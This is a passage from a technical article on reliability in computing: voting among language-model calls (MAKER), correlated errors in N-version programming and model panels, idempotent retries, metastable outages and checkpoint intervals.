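The formula also shows why the steps should be small. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves, each right 99% of the time, it would almost never get all of them right. The right answer would have to appear several times to win the vote, which would take an enormous number of calls. With one move per call, a mistake wastes only one short reply.

### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often several models got a single move wrong. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the smaller gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini over the open model gpt-oss-20B, which would have cost even less, because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the one hosting the open model. The error rates barely changed as the number of disks grew, so it was reasonable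 to predict the long run from a sample.

They calculated that a lead of three would give at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula, this implies that the model got about 0.02% to 0.4% of single moves wrong, which is better than the 99% accuracy in the table. The run then produced all 1,048,575 moves without an error. *Ingest*, a page of notes on the paper, gives the cost as about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move.

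This was a single run, so it is consistent with the predicted success rate but doesn't test it closely. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program also solves the puzzle perfectly. They wanted to find out whether a language model could follow instructions for a million steps in a row, and at this task it could.

Most moves in the run needed only three valid votes, but one took 18 rounds. That would have been practically impossible if every move had been equally easy, so this move must have been much harder for the model than the rest, though the team could not identify why. An earlier test had shown no sign of such hard moves. The team had run the model twice on the same 10,000 sample moves, and no move was wrong both times. But the sample covered only 1% of the job and could easily have missed a few hard moves.

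Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly with these hard moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but long replies were too rare to affect the average much. The team counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two such moves. There were many more when the program accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones, and fewer when it discarded both kinds.

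### Where step-by-step voting breaks down

MAKER needs someone to know the right steps in advance. In the Hanoi test, every prompt included the strategy. Voting on single moves can't reveal that a strategy is wrong, so a system could carry out a bad plan without a single error. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which some agents propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, though that task also has a clear procedure.

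Later work supports splitting tasks up but is less clear about how much context each call should get. *LEAD* (2026) reports that on long puzzles, isolating each reasoning step improved reliability more than merely shortening the text the model reads. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), one model directs the calculation of an MD5 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, while another does the arithmetic. Success depended on majority voting over the arithmetic, as in MAKER. But the directing model also had to keep its earlier reasoning in its context, whereas MAKER deliberately discards earlier reasoning.

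Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. MAKER counts two replies as the same vote only if they match exactly, which works for a move like "disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2". But two good versions of a paragraph or a program would count as votes for different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting a language model judge whether answers are equivalent, but the voter could then make mistakes too. If that judge caused a wrong choice on one step in 1,000, a million-step job would contain about 1,000 errors, however many votes the system collected.

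The condition most likely to fail is that the right answer must be more likely than any single wrong one, though it can come up less than half the time. If the right answer has a 40% chance and no wrong answer has more than 10%, a required lead of ten votes makes the right answer beat its closest rival about a million times as often as it loses. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on even one step, that answer wins 77% of the time with a required lead of three and 98% with a lead of ten, which is enough to ruin the job.

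*LEAD* reports this failure in its experiments, where a model that was competent on almost every step could be consistently wrong on one, and majority voting didn't correct the error. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the question for each vote, which would help if a particular wording causes the error but not if the model lacks the knowledge. More generally, adding voters helps much less when they share mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with an error correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

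*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes another system that splits up tasks and votes. It classes wrong answers as crash faults because models don't mean to deceive, but a crash fault normally means that a part has stopped, and a model that gives a wrong answer hasn't. The system's rule that 2f + 1 copies can outvote f wrong ones among them still holds as long as a trusted voter collects all the answers. Machines that have to agree without such a voter may need more copies.

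### Networks with missing answers

MAKER votes on one step at a time, but the steps of many tasks constrain each other, and a network of agents can use those constraints to fill in missing answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts the theory of error-correcting codes to this case. In its model, a task consists of many claims, each right or wrong. One agent examines each claim, and other agents check small groups of claims together. An agent may abstain, a check may fail to finish, and a message between agents may get lost.

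Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with a mistake in step 3. The agents for steps 1 and 2 report that their steps are valid, and those for steps 3 and 4 abstain. A check of steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 is valid. A check of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, the mistake must be in step 3. A check of steps 2, 3 and 4 runs out of time, but the network doesn't need it.

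A passing check is more useful here than a failing one because it clears every step it covers. A failing check identifies the mistake only if all the other steps in its group are known to be valid. If the agent for step 2 had also abstained, the network could not have determined whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong.

For large networks, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that a formula predicts what share of the claims stays unresolved after each round of messages. A special case of it is the standard formula for low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few bits. Suppose each claim belongs to three checks, and each check reports the parity of six claims. A check can resolve a claim only if it knows the other five. If a share e of the claims has no verdict at the start, the share x of unresolved messages changes in each round to

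e × (1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

If e is 40%, x eventually falls to zero and the checks recover every claim. If e is 45%, the process stops with about 32% of the claims unresolved. The limit is about 43%, so a small change in the quality of the parts can determine whether the whole works, as with von Neumann's gates.

Real checks behave more like the proof example than like parity checks, and the general theorem covers both. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also prove that abstaining agents, unfinished checks and lost messages don't combine into a single noise level, so a designer has to work out the gain from each improvement separately. In small networks, some groups of claims can stay unresolved however long the agents exchange messages, because every check on the group either lacks a result or has too many unknowns. Adding the right checks removes all such groups up to a chosen size. In large networks,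 no other method that uses only local messages and never certifies a wrong value leaves fewer claims unresolved.

The theorems assume that the network of claims and checks has few short loops, that agents and checks fail independently, and that a verdict may be missing but is never wrong. The last assumption fits Lean's kernel, which may run out of time but is designed never to accept a false step. It doesn't fit the language-model judges that accepted a lone colon as an answer. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik say that confident mistakes need a different theory, yet they list MAKER among the applications. MAKER uses voting because its model's answers can be wrong.

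In the proof example, one wrong verdict is enough to make the network locate the mistake in the wrong step. Suppose the agent for step 3 wrongly reports that its step is valid, while the agent for step 2 abstains. The check of steps 1, 2 and 3 still fails, so the network locates the mistake in step 2.

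## What if the copies make the same mistake?

Running three identical copies of a program and taking a majority vote protects against a temporary hardware fault, but not against a bug, because all three copies contain it. In the late 1970s engineers proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input, and many supporters assumed that people who worked separately would make different mistakes.

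### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult reference books but not each other, and every program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which they had checked far more thoroughly.

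Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and eight failed together on two of those. A program by a student in Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one by a student in California failed 936 times. If those two had failed independently, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

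About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not after rounding. The cosines of 0.5° and 1° are 0.99996 and 0.99985, so a comparison to three decimal places treats the angles as equal. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as when it is 0°. The student with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

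### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Suppose that for each input x, a share θ(x) of all the programmers who might do the job would write a program that fails on x. If a company picks two programmers at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and by the definition of variance

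average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Programs by separate authors fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others. The chance that two programs both fail on an input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs, and independence predicts only the first term. Suppose 10% of programmers get each of the hardest 1% of inputs wrong, and nobody gets the rest wrong. One program then fails on 0.1% of inputs on average, so independence predicts that two programs both fail on 0.0001%. They actually both fail on 0.01%, which is 100 times that rate.

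In Eckhardt and Lee's model, more versions are not always better. Suppose 1% of the inputs are hard, and 60% of programmers' versions fail on each of them, while 2% fail on each of the other inputs. Majority voting removes nearly all the mistakes on the easy inputs, but makes a wrong result more likely on the hard ones. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

| Versions | On the hard inputs | On the other inputs | Total |
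|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60% | 1.98% | 2.58% |
| 3 | 0.65% | 0.12% | 0.77% |
| 5 | 0.68% | 0.01% | 0.69% |
| 7 | 0.71% | almost 0 | 0.71% |
| very many | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |

The best number of versions here is five, and a large panel would fail more often than a panel of three.

The model assumes that all the versions come from the same pool of programmers. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes a refinement in which different development methods make different inputs hard. The versions can then fail together less often than if they failed independently. In a project on nuclear reactor protection, for example, one program had a faulty part whose wrong answer was always 1, and the matching part of another program had a fault whose wrong answer was always 0. The two parts could never both be wrong on the same input, because one of those answers had to be correct.

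### An argument about method

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment for years, led by Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, whose definitions of fault, error and failure became standard, and three of his former students. They thought that the students in the experiment had written the programs too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow really different designs. In the critics' own experiment, six teams followed a stricter process to write flight-control software. They removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and found only one identical pair among them.

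In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any for which the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that a voter fails when wrong outputs coincide, even if the underlying faults differ. In their data, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs often caused failures on the same input. The critics' specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, so their teams had little room to differ. A NASA group under Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs and also rejected the assumption that they failed independently.

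The critics had never tested independence themselves, so on this point Knight and Leveson had the better case. But their task may exaggerate the problem. The interceptor program combines many conditions with a logical "or", which is true if any condition is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the mistake shows only on inputs for which all the others are false. Those inputs are the same for every version, so even unrelated mistakes show up together. Bishop therefore thinks the interceptor could be close to a worst case. Even when programs left little room for this effect, versions still failed together, mostly because several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem in the same way.

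Voting did help. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures more than 600-fold. For the NASA programs, the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a 30-fold improvement, but Bishop reports only a fourfold one. He adds that the gain depended heavily on which three programs were chosen. Depending on how the system was operating, 60% to 80% of the NASA trios masked every failure, while about one in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less.

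Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, read the experiments as confirming that diverse software is more reliable than a single version "on average". Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, also considered several versions cheaper in the long run, especially where failures are costly.

### How much correlation costs

The error correlation ρ measures how much more often two parts are wrong on the same input than independent parts would be. It is 0 for independent parts. To calculate it, engineers count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If the parts are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

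p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the rate at which both parts fail if they are independent, and the rest is due to correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to language models that check the same claims. In one example, the first checker is wrong 10% of the time and the second 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. However correlated their errors are, both can't be wrong more than 5% of the time, because the second checker is wrong only that often.

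| Error correlation | Both are wrong | Share of the better checker's errors that the other misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 100% |

A given correlation between errors multiplies joint failures by a larger factor when errors are rarer. The two student programs that failed together 325 times have an error correlation of only about 0.22, but this made joint failures 150 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

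Correlation also limits what extra votes are worth. Suppose n voters are each wrong with probability p. The share of wrong votes varies from question to question, and if the voters are independent, its variance is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has error correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p), and the variance becomes p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. A panel of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

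independent voters would have the same variance, so engineers call this the effective number of votes. It can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 voters | 9 voters | 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli, who found that a panel of nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44.

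Safety engineers often use a simpler measure, the common-cause factor, which is the share of a part's failures whose cause makes all the copies fail at once. Suppose each of three copies fails 1% of the time. Without common causes, a majority fails 0.03% of the time. With a factor of 10%, shared causes make all three fail 0.1% of the time, and the system's total failure rate is 0.12%. Adding copies can't bring that rate below 0.1%. Published factors for redundant hardware range from about 7% to 40%. Knight and Leveson's results imply a factor of roughly 6%, since a majority of three programs failed about 6% as often as one program.

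### Do language models fail together?

For decades, the cost of writing a program several times mostly limited N-version programming to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with it, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which is a good reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

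In 2025, Elliot Kim and others compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the study found substantial error correlations, which were higher between models from the same provider and between more accurate models. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all of them.

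Chen argues that pairwise correlation is the wrong thing to measure. Here are two imaginary panels, each with three models (A, B and C) that answer four questions.

| Question | Wrong models in panel 1 | Wrong models in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so the error correlation is zero. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in panel 1 and only one in panel 2. No method of choosing among the models' answers could get question 1 right in panel 1, whereas a perfect judge could get all four questions right in panel 2.

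Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers to measure how often they are all wrong at once. Every model failed on 17 of 330 competition-style mathematics questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model he fitted to all the pairwise correlations between the models predicted 2.3%. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 8%, so the excess over the prediction is probably real but its size is uncertain. Errors in the answer key could also account for some of the 17, since they would make every model look wrong. On this sample, no vote among these models could score above 94.8%.

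Room for improvement doesn't guarantee a gain either. On an easier mixture of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and always picking a correct answer when at least one model gave one would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four programs that choose a model for each question, and none captured more than 9% of the difference.

### Mixing models from different companies

Developers often choose models from different companies or families, hoping they will fail differently. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families that judged whether claims were true. They used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models in a pair accepted the same false claim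 almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9%) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

The formula for joint errors explains most of this. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors, the false claims both accept, from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. A designer who accepts a weaker model to gain diversity can easily end up with more joint errors.

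Including weaker models can also make a vote worse than its best member. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models on three benchmarks. The majority beat the best member in 10% of the trios on a broad knowledge test, 5% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.6% on questions that require facts from several documents. The comparison is demanding because Kim chose the best member using the same questions that scored the vote, and many of the trios combined a strong model with weak ones. In every trio, at least one other model was right on some question that the best one got wrong, but voting usually didn't turn those correct answers into a higher score than the best member's.

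*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a more practical task. The system extracts a substance's official hazard statements from images of European Chemicals Agency web pages. Three models did this ten times for each of nine substances. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed seven times, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run on their own computers, failed 30 times.

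The majority vote masked 36 of the 37 individual failures and was wrong once, but one model made no mistakes, so the vote could not beat it. With so few substances, chance could have influenced both results. Gemini failed on only one substance and Qwen on three others, so the two never failed together. If each model's difficult substances were random, there would be no overlap about 57% of the time.

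The vote failed only once, because of its backup rule. When a server error lost a Gemini call, the rule required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them left out a statement. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a voter that failed on 5% of inputs would largely erase the vote's advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

### When more votes do help

Repeated sampling helps when a model's errors differ from one attempt to the next. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested small models on four benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, a single attempt was right 74.2% of the time, and the most common of several answers was right 80.8% of the time. On much harder competition problems, sampling raised the score only from 11.65% to 12.45%. When a model usually gets a question wrong, the right answer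 is seldom its most common one, so voting helps little.

Yang and colleagues then replaced the vote with an auditing model. Their system finds the step where the models' reasoning diverges, and the auditor chooses the branch with the better evidence, regardless of how many models took it. This scored about three percentage points higher than majority voting on average. On school problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered 65% of the correct answers. The system still makes mistakes, and it can't help when every model is wrong.

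Choosing models for diversity can also help, if they differ in ways that affect their errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that the most accurate models form the best panel when errors are independent, then shows how correlation changes this. In its model of equally correlated voters, an unlimited number of voters who are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 in the hidden factors behind their errors, would together still be wrong about 12% of the time. The paper proposes adding models one by one according to how much new information each contributes, and this method beat picking the most accurate models on three datasets.

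In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou tested a way to choose diverse models without knowing which questions they get wrong. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than apart, since shared patterns make text compress better. They then removed the part of the result that depended only on the answers' length and characters.

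Pairs with less in common by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Differences in the meaning of answers were much less useful for predicting shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou then picked the 200 most diverse panels of five models and compared them with equally capable panels. By majority vote, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for the others, and 72.4 correct answers, against 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. The gain was small, and Tieman and Markou suspect that existing models are too similar to offer much more.

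### What to measure before adding copies

A designer can't predict a panel's accuracy from the accuracy of its members. They need to run all the candidate models on the same questions, drawn from the kind of work the system will do, and record which models get each one wrong. They can use half of the questions to pick the best single model and the other half to compare that model with the panel's vote, which avoids giving the model credit for a lucky score.

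Suppose the best model is wrong on 12% of the questions and all the models are wrong on the same 5%. Voting can then improve on the best model by at most seven percentage points. If the majority is wrong on 11%, most of the possible gain is on questions where a minority is right, and a better checker may help more than more voters. If all the models are wrong on the same 11%, the designer needs a better model, a different source of information or a person. The test should include the voter and what it does when a model doesn't answer, as the lost Gemini call shows.

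Designers often have no answer key for the questions users ask. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this by presenting a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims in the same six of 100 pairs, they share at least six errors. They may share many more, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself.

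The number of versions a system needs also depends on what it can safely do when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed, and an Airbus A310 flap control that disconnected itself in the same situation. Such a system is dangerous only when both programs are wrong in the same way. A system that must always act needs at least three versions, so that a majority can decide when one disagrees.

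Measuring rare joint errors takes a very large test. Suppose two models are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about once in 10,000 questions. With an error correlation of only 0.05, both are wrong about six times as often, but a test of 1,000 questions would still more likely than not contain no joint errors.

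## When is it safe to try again?

A panel of models does all the work several times, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Most software does the work once and repeats it only if something seems to have failed. That takes much less work, but repeating an action can do harm if the first attempt succeeded, and the sender often can't find out whether it did.

### A request without a reply

Suppose an online shop asks a payment service to charge a customer 50 dollars and gets no answer before its timeout, the limit on how long it will wait. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have charged the card but its reply got lost. The request may also still be on its way, and the charge may go through after the shop has stopped waiting. The shop can't tell which of these happened. If it sends the request again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it gives up, it may never get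 the money. Even an error message from the service doesn't prove that nothing happened, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out.

Some operations are idempotent, which means that doing them several times has the same effect as doing them once. Marking an order as paid is idempotent, but charging 50 dollars is not. A service can make the charge safe to repeat by accepting a request key, a label that identifies one intended payment:

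1. The shop creates a unique key for the payment, say order-7731, and saves it.
2. It sends the request with the key. The service charges the card and records the key with the result.
3. The reply gets lost, and the shop's timer runs out.
4. The shop sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service finds the key in its records and returns the original result without charging the card again.

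If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the key and charges the card. If the first request is still in flight, whichever copy arrives first causes the charge, and when the other arrives, the service finds the key already recorded and doesn't charge again. The payment company Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different details, such as another amount. The service must record the key and make the charge as one indivisible step, because a crash between the two would again leave it unclear whether the card had been charged. The shop can't add this protection itself because it doesn't control the service's records.

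Where a service accepts no keys, the shop can look up whether the charge exists before it tries again. This works if the charge went through and only the reply was lost. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that it can't work in general. Suppose the shop's procedure always completes the payment within ten minutes when the first request is lost, which means it must send a second request in that time. If the first request is instead delayed for more than ten minutes, the shop can't tell the difference, so it still sends the second request and the customer pays twice. Waiting before the lookup solves the problem only if the shop knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish one.

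### How retries bring a system down

Suppose a website calls an order service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database. The website and the two services each make up to three attempts. If the database fails, one click can lead to three calls to the order service, nine to the payment service and 27 to the database. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, gives an example with five layers that retry, which leads to 243 database calls. Engineers at Amazon and Google therefore advise retrying at only one layer.

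A single layer of retries can also overload a server. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry those a second later, along with 10,100 new requests, so the server then rejects 200. The number rejected grows by 100 every second. After a minute, the server receives 6,000 retries a second, although the rate of new requests has not changed.

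One way to limit this growth is exponential backoff, in which a client doubles its waiting time after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. Clients that failed at the same moment would still retry together, so programmers add jitter, a random delay. If 1,000 clients each choose a random moment in a four-second window, about 250 retry each second instead of 1,000 at once.

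Backoff only postpones the extra requests, so clients also need a retry budget. According to Google's *Handling Overload*, Google allows three attempts per request and limits retries to 10% of each client's requests. In a severe overload, the three-attempt limit alone would let traffic almost triple, but the 10% budget keeps it to about 1.1 times what it would be without retries. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, now combines a retry quota with backoff and jitter by default in its programming kits for customers, according to its *Retry behavior*.

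A timeout that is too short causes retries of requests that would have succeeded. Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and then set the limit to the time within which 99.9% of requests normally finish.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

An overloaded system can stay overloaded after the original problem has gone, when its own reaction keeps it there. Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Marc Brooker (2021) thought they overstated how new the idea was, since control engineers and others had long known the pattern, but he welcomed the attention to it.

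*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. Clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. The server catches up after a small surge in demand, but after a large one the backlog grows forever, even though new requests have returned to 30 per step.

If the queue stays well above 140 requests, every client waits more than four steps, so clients send every request at least twice. At least 60 requests then arrive per step, and the server spends much of its time on requests it has already answered. Limiting clients to one retry per request would not help, because the server can handle only 35 requests per step. A 10% retry budget would help, because only 33 would arrive. In the simulation, exponential backoff also removed the failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues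 prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting that backoff adds.

Operators often run systems in a state where this can happen, because it saves money. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of the traffic, the system can serve 3,000 requests a second. But if the cache loses its contents at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

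Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and operators usually had to turn away work to recover. Public reports cover mostly severe outages and often omit details, so the study can't show how common metastable failures are.

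AWS had another such failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it began in the software that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services need. Several copies of a program apply address plans independently, so that one can fail without harm. One copy checked that its plan was the newest before it started, but did not check again. It ran unusually late and overwrote a newer plan with its old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as outdated, which left DynamoDB with no address at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time.

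Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of its leases, which are regularly renewed records it needs to start a customer's virtual machine on a server. It tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and it queued new ones. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. the engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the managing machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

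The three hours between repairing the address and restoring the leases fit the definition of a metastable failure. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., but much of the later delay came from a backlog of network updates and the limits the engineers had imposed. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulators and imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable, but finding unknown cases in a real system remains hard.

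### How often to save the work

After a crash, a long computation such as an AI training run can return to its latest checkpoint. Engineers call this rollback. Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in a crash.

Suppose each checkpoint takes time C, failures occur every M on average, and the computation saves its state after every T of work. Saving takes up about C/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints and wastes T/2 of work, so failures take up about T/(2M). The total share lost is

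C/T + T/(2M).

As T grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises. The sum is smallest where the two changes cancel, so that C/T² = 1/(2M), which gives

T = √(2CM).

If a checkpoint takes 5 minutes and failures occur every 3 hours, close to the rate Meta reported for 16,000 GPUs, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 5 × 180), or about 42 minutes.

| Interval | Lost to saving | Lost to failures | Total |
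|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 33.3% | 4.2% | 37.5% |
| 30 minutes | 16.7% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| 42 minutes | 11.9% | 11.7% | 23.6% |
| 60 minutes | 8.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 120 minutes | 4.2% | 33.3% | 37.5% |

Intervals of 30 and 60 minutes are almost as good as the best one, so an engineer needs only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Making checkpoints faster helps more than fine-tuning the interval. If saving took a quarter as long, the best interval would be 21 minutes and the loss would fall to about 12%.

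The formula leaves out restart time, which doesn't depend on the interval, and it works well only if writing a checkpoint takes little time compared with the time between failures. It also assumes that the computation stops as soon as something goes wrong. If a corrupted value goes unnoticed for two hours, the last two or three checkpoints probably also contain it, so operators need to keep older ones.

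### When an agent tries again

A language model normally draws its words at random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. If an agent completes a task 60% of the time, attempts are independent and a reliable checker recognises success, the agent will succeed within three attempts 94% of the time. Suppose instead that 20% of tasks have a false statement in the prompt that makes success impossible, and the agent succeeds 75% of the time on the rest. It still completes 60% of tasks on the first attempt, but only 79% within three, and more attempts cannot raise this above 80%. Without a checker, the agent may treat a failed attempt as finished and never retry.

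One complication Wang and colleagues describe is that a language model writes its request again when it retries, whereas an ordinary program resends a stored copy. The new version may contain a different wording, amount or key, in which case the service treats it as a new request. In Li's experiments, agents retried with the original key 432 times while the first request was still in progress, and never caused a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both duplicated the action. Li suggests that the harness, the software around the model, should fix one key for each intended action and overwrite whatever key the model supplies.

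An agent's saved state can also be intact but false. If an agent has noted that a colleague approved a plan when nobody did, the note will pass its checksum, and every attempt that starts from it will repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs.

A checkpoint restores the agent but not the outside world. An agent restored to its state before a payment may pay again, because its memory has no record of the first payment.

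Li measured how often agents repeat actions by mistake. Li ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers and announcing a software release, and compared the results with a hidden record of every action that took effect. The instructions were to make each action happen exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

| What happened to the agent's request | Runs with a duplicate |
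|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but reported an error | 8% |
| The request was still in flight after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strongest models almost always checked for the result before retrying, which is enough when only the reply was lost. But if the request is still in transit, the check finds nothing. All 123 agents that waited a minute or more before resending such a request still caused a duplicate. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees a normal success message and has no reason to check.

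When Li let every action carry a key, the models used keys almost every time, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs and took about 50 minutes per run, while software that attached keys automatically did so in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half. Li simulated the services, and in practice only a service's provider can add support for keys.

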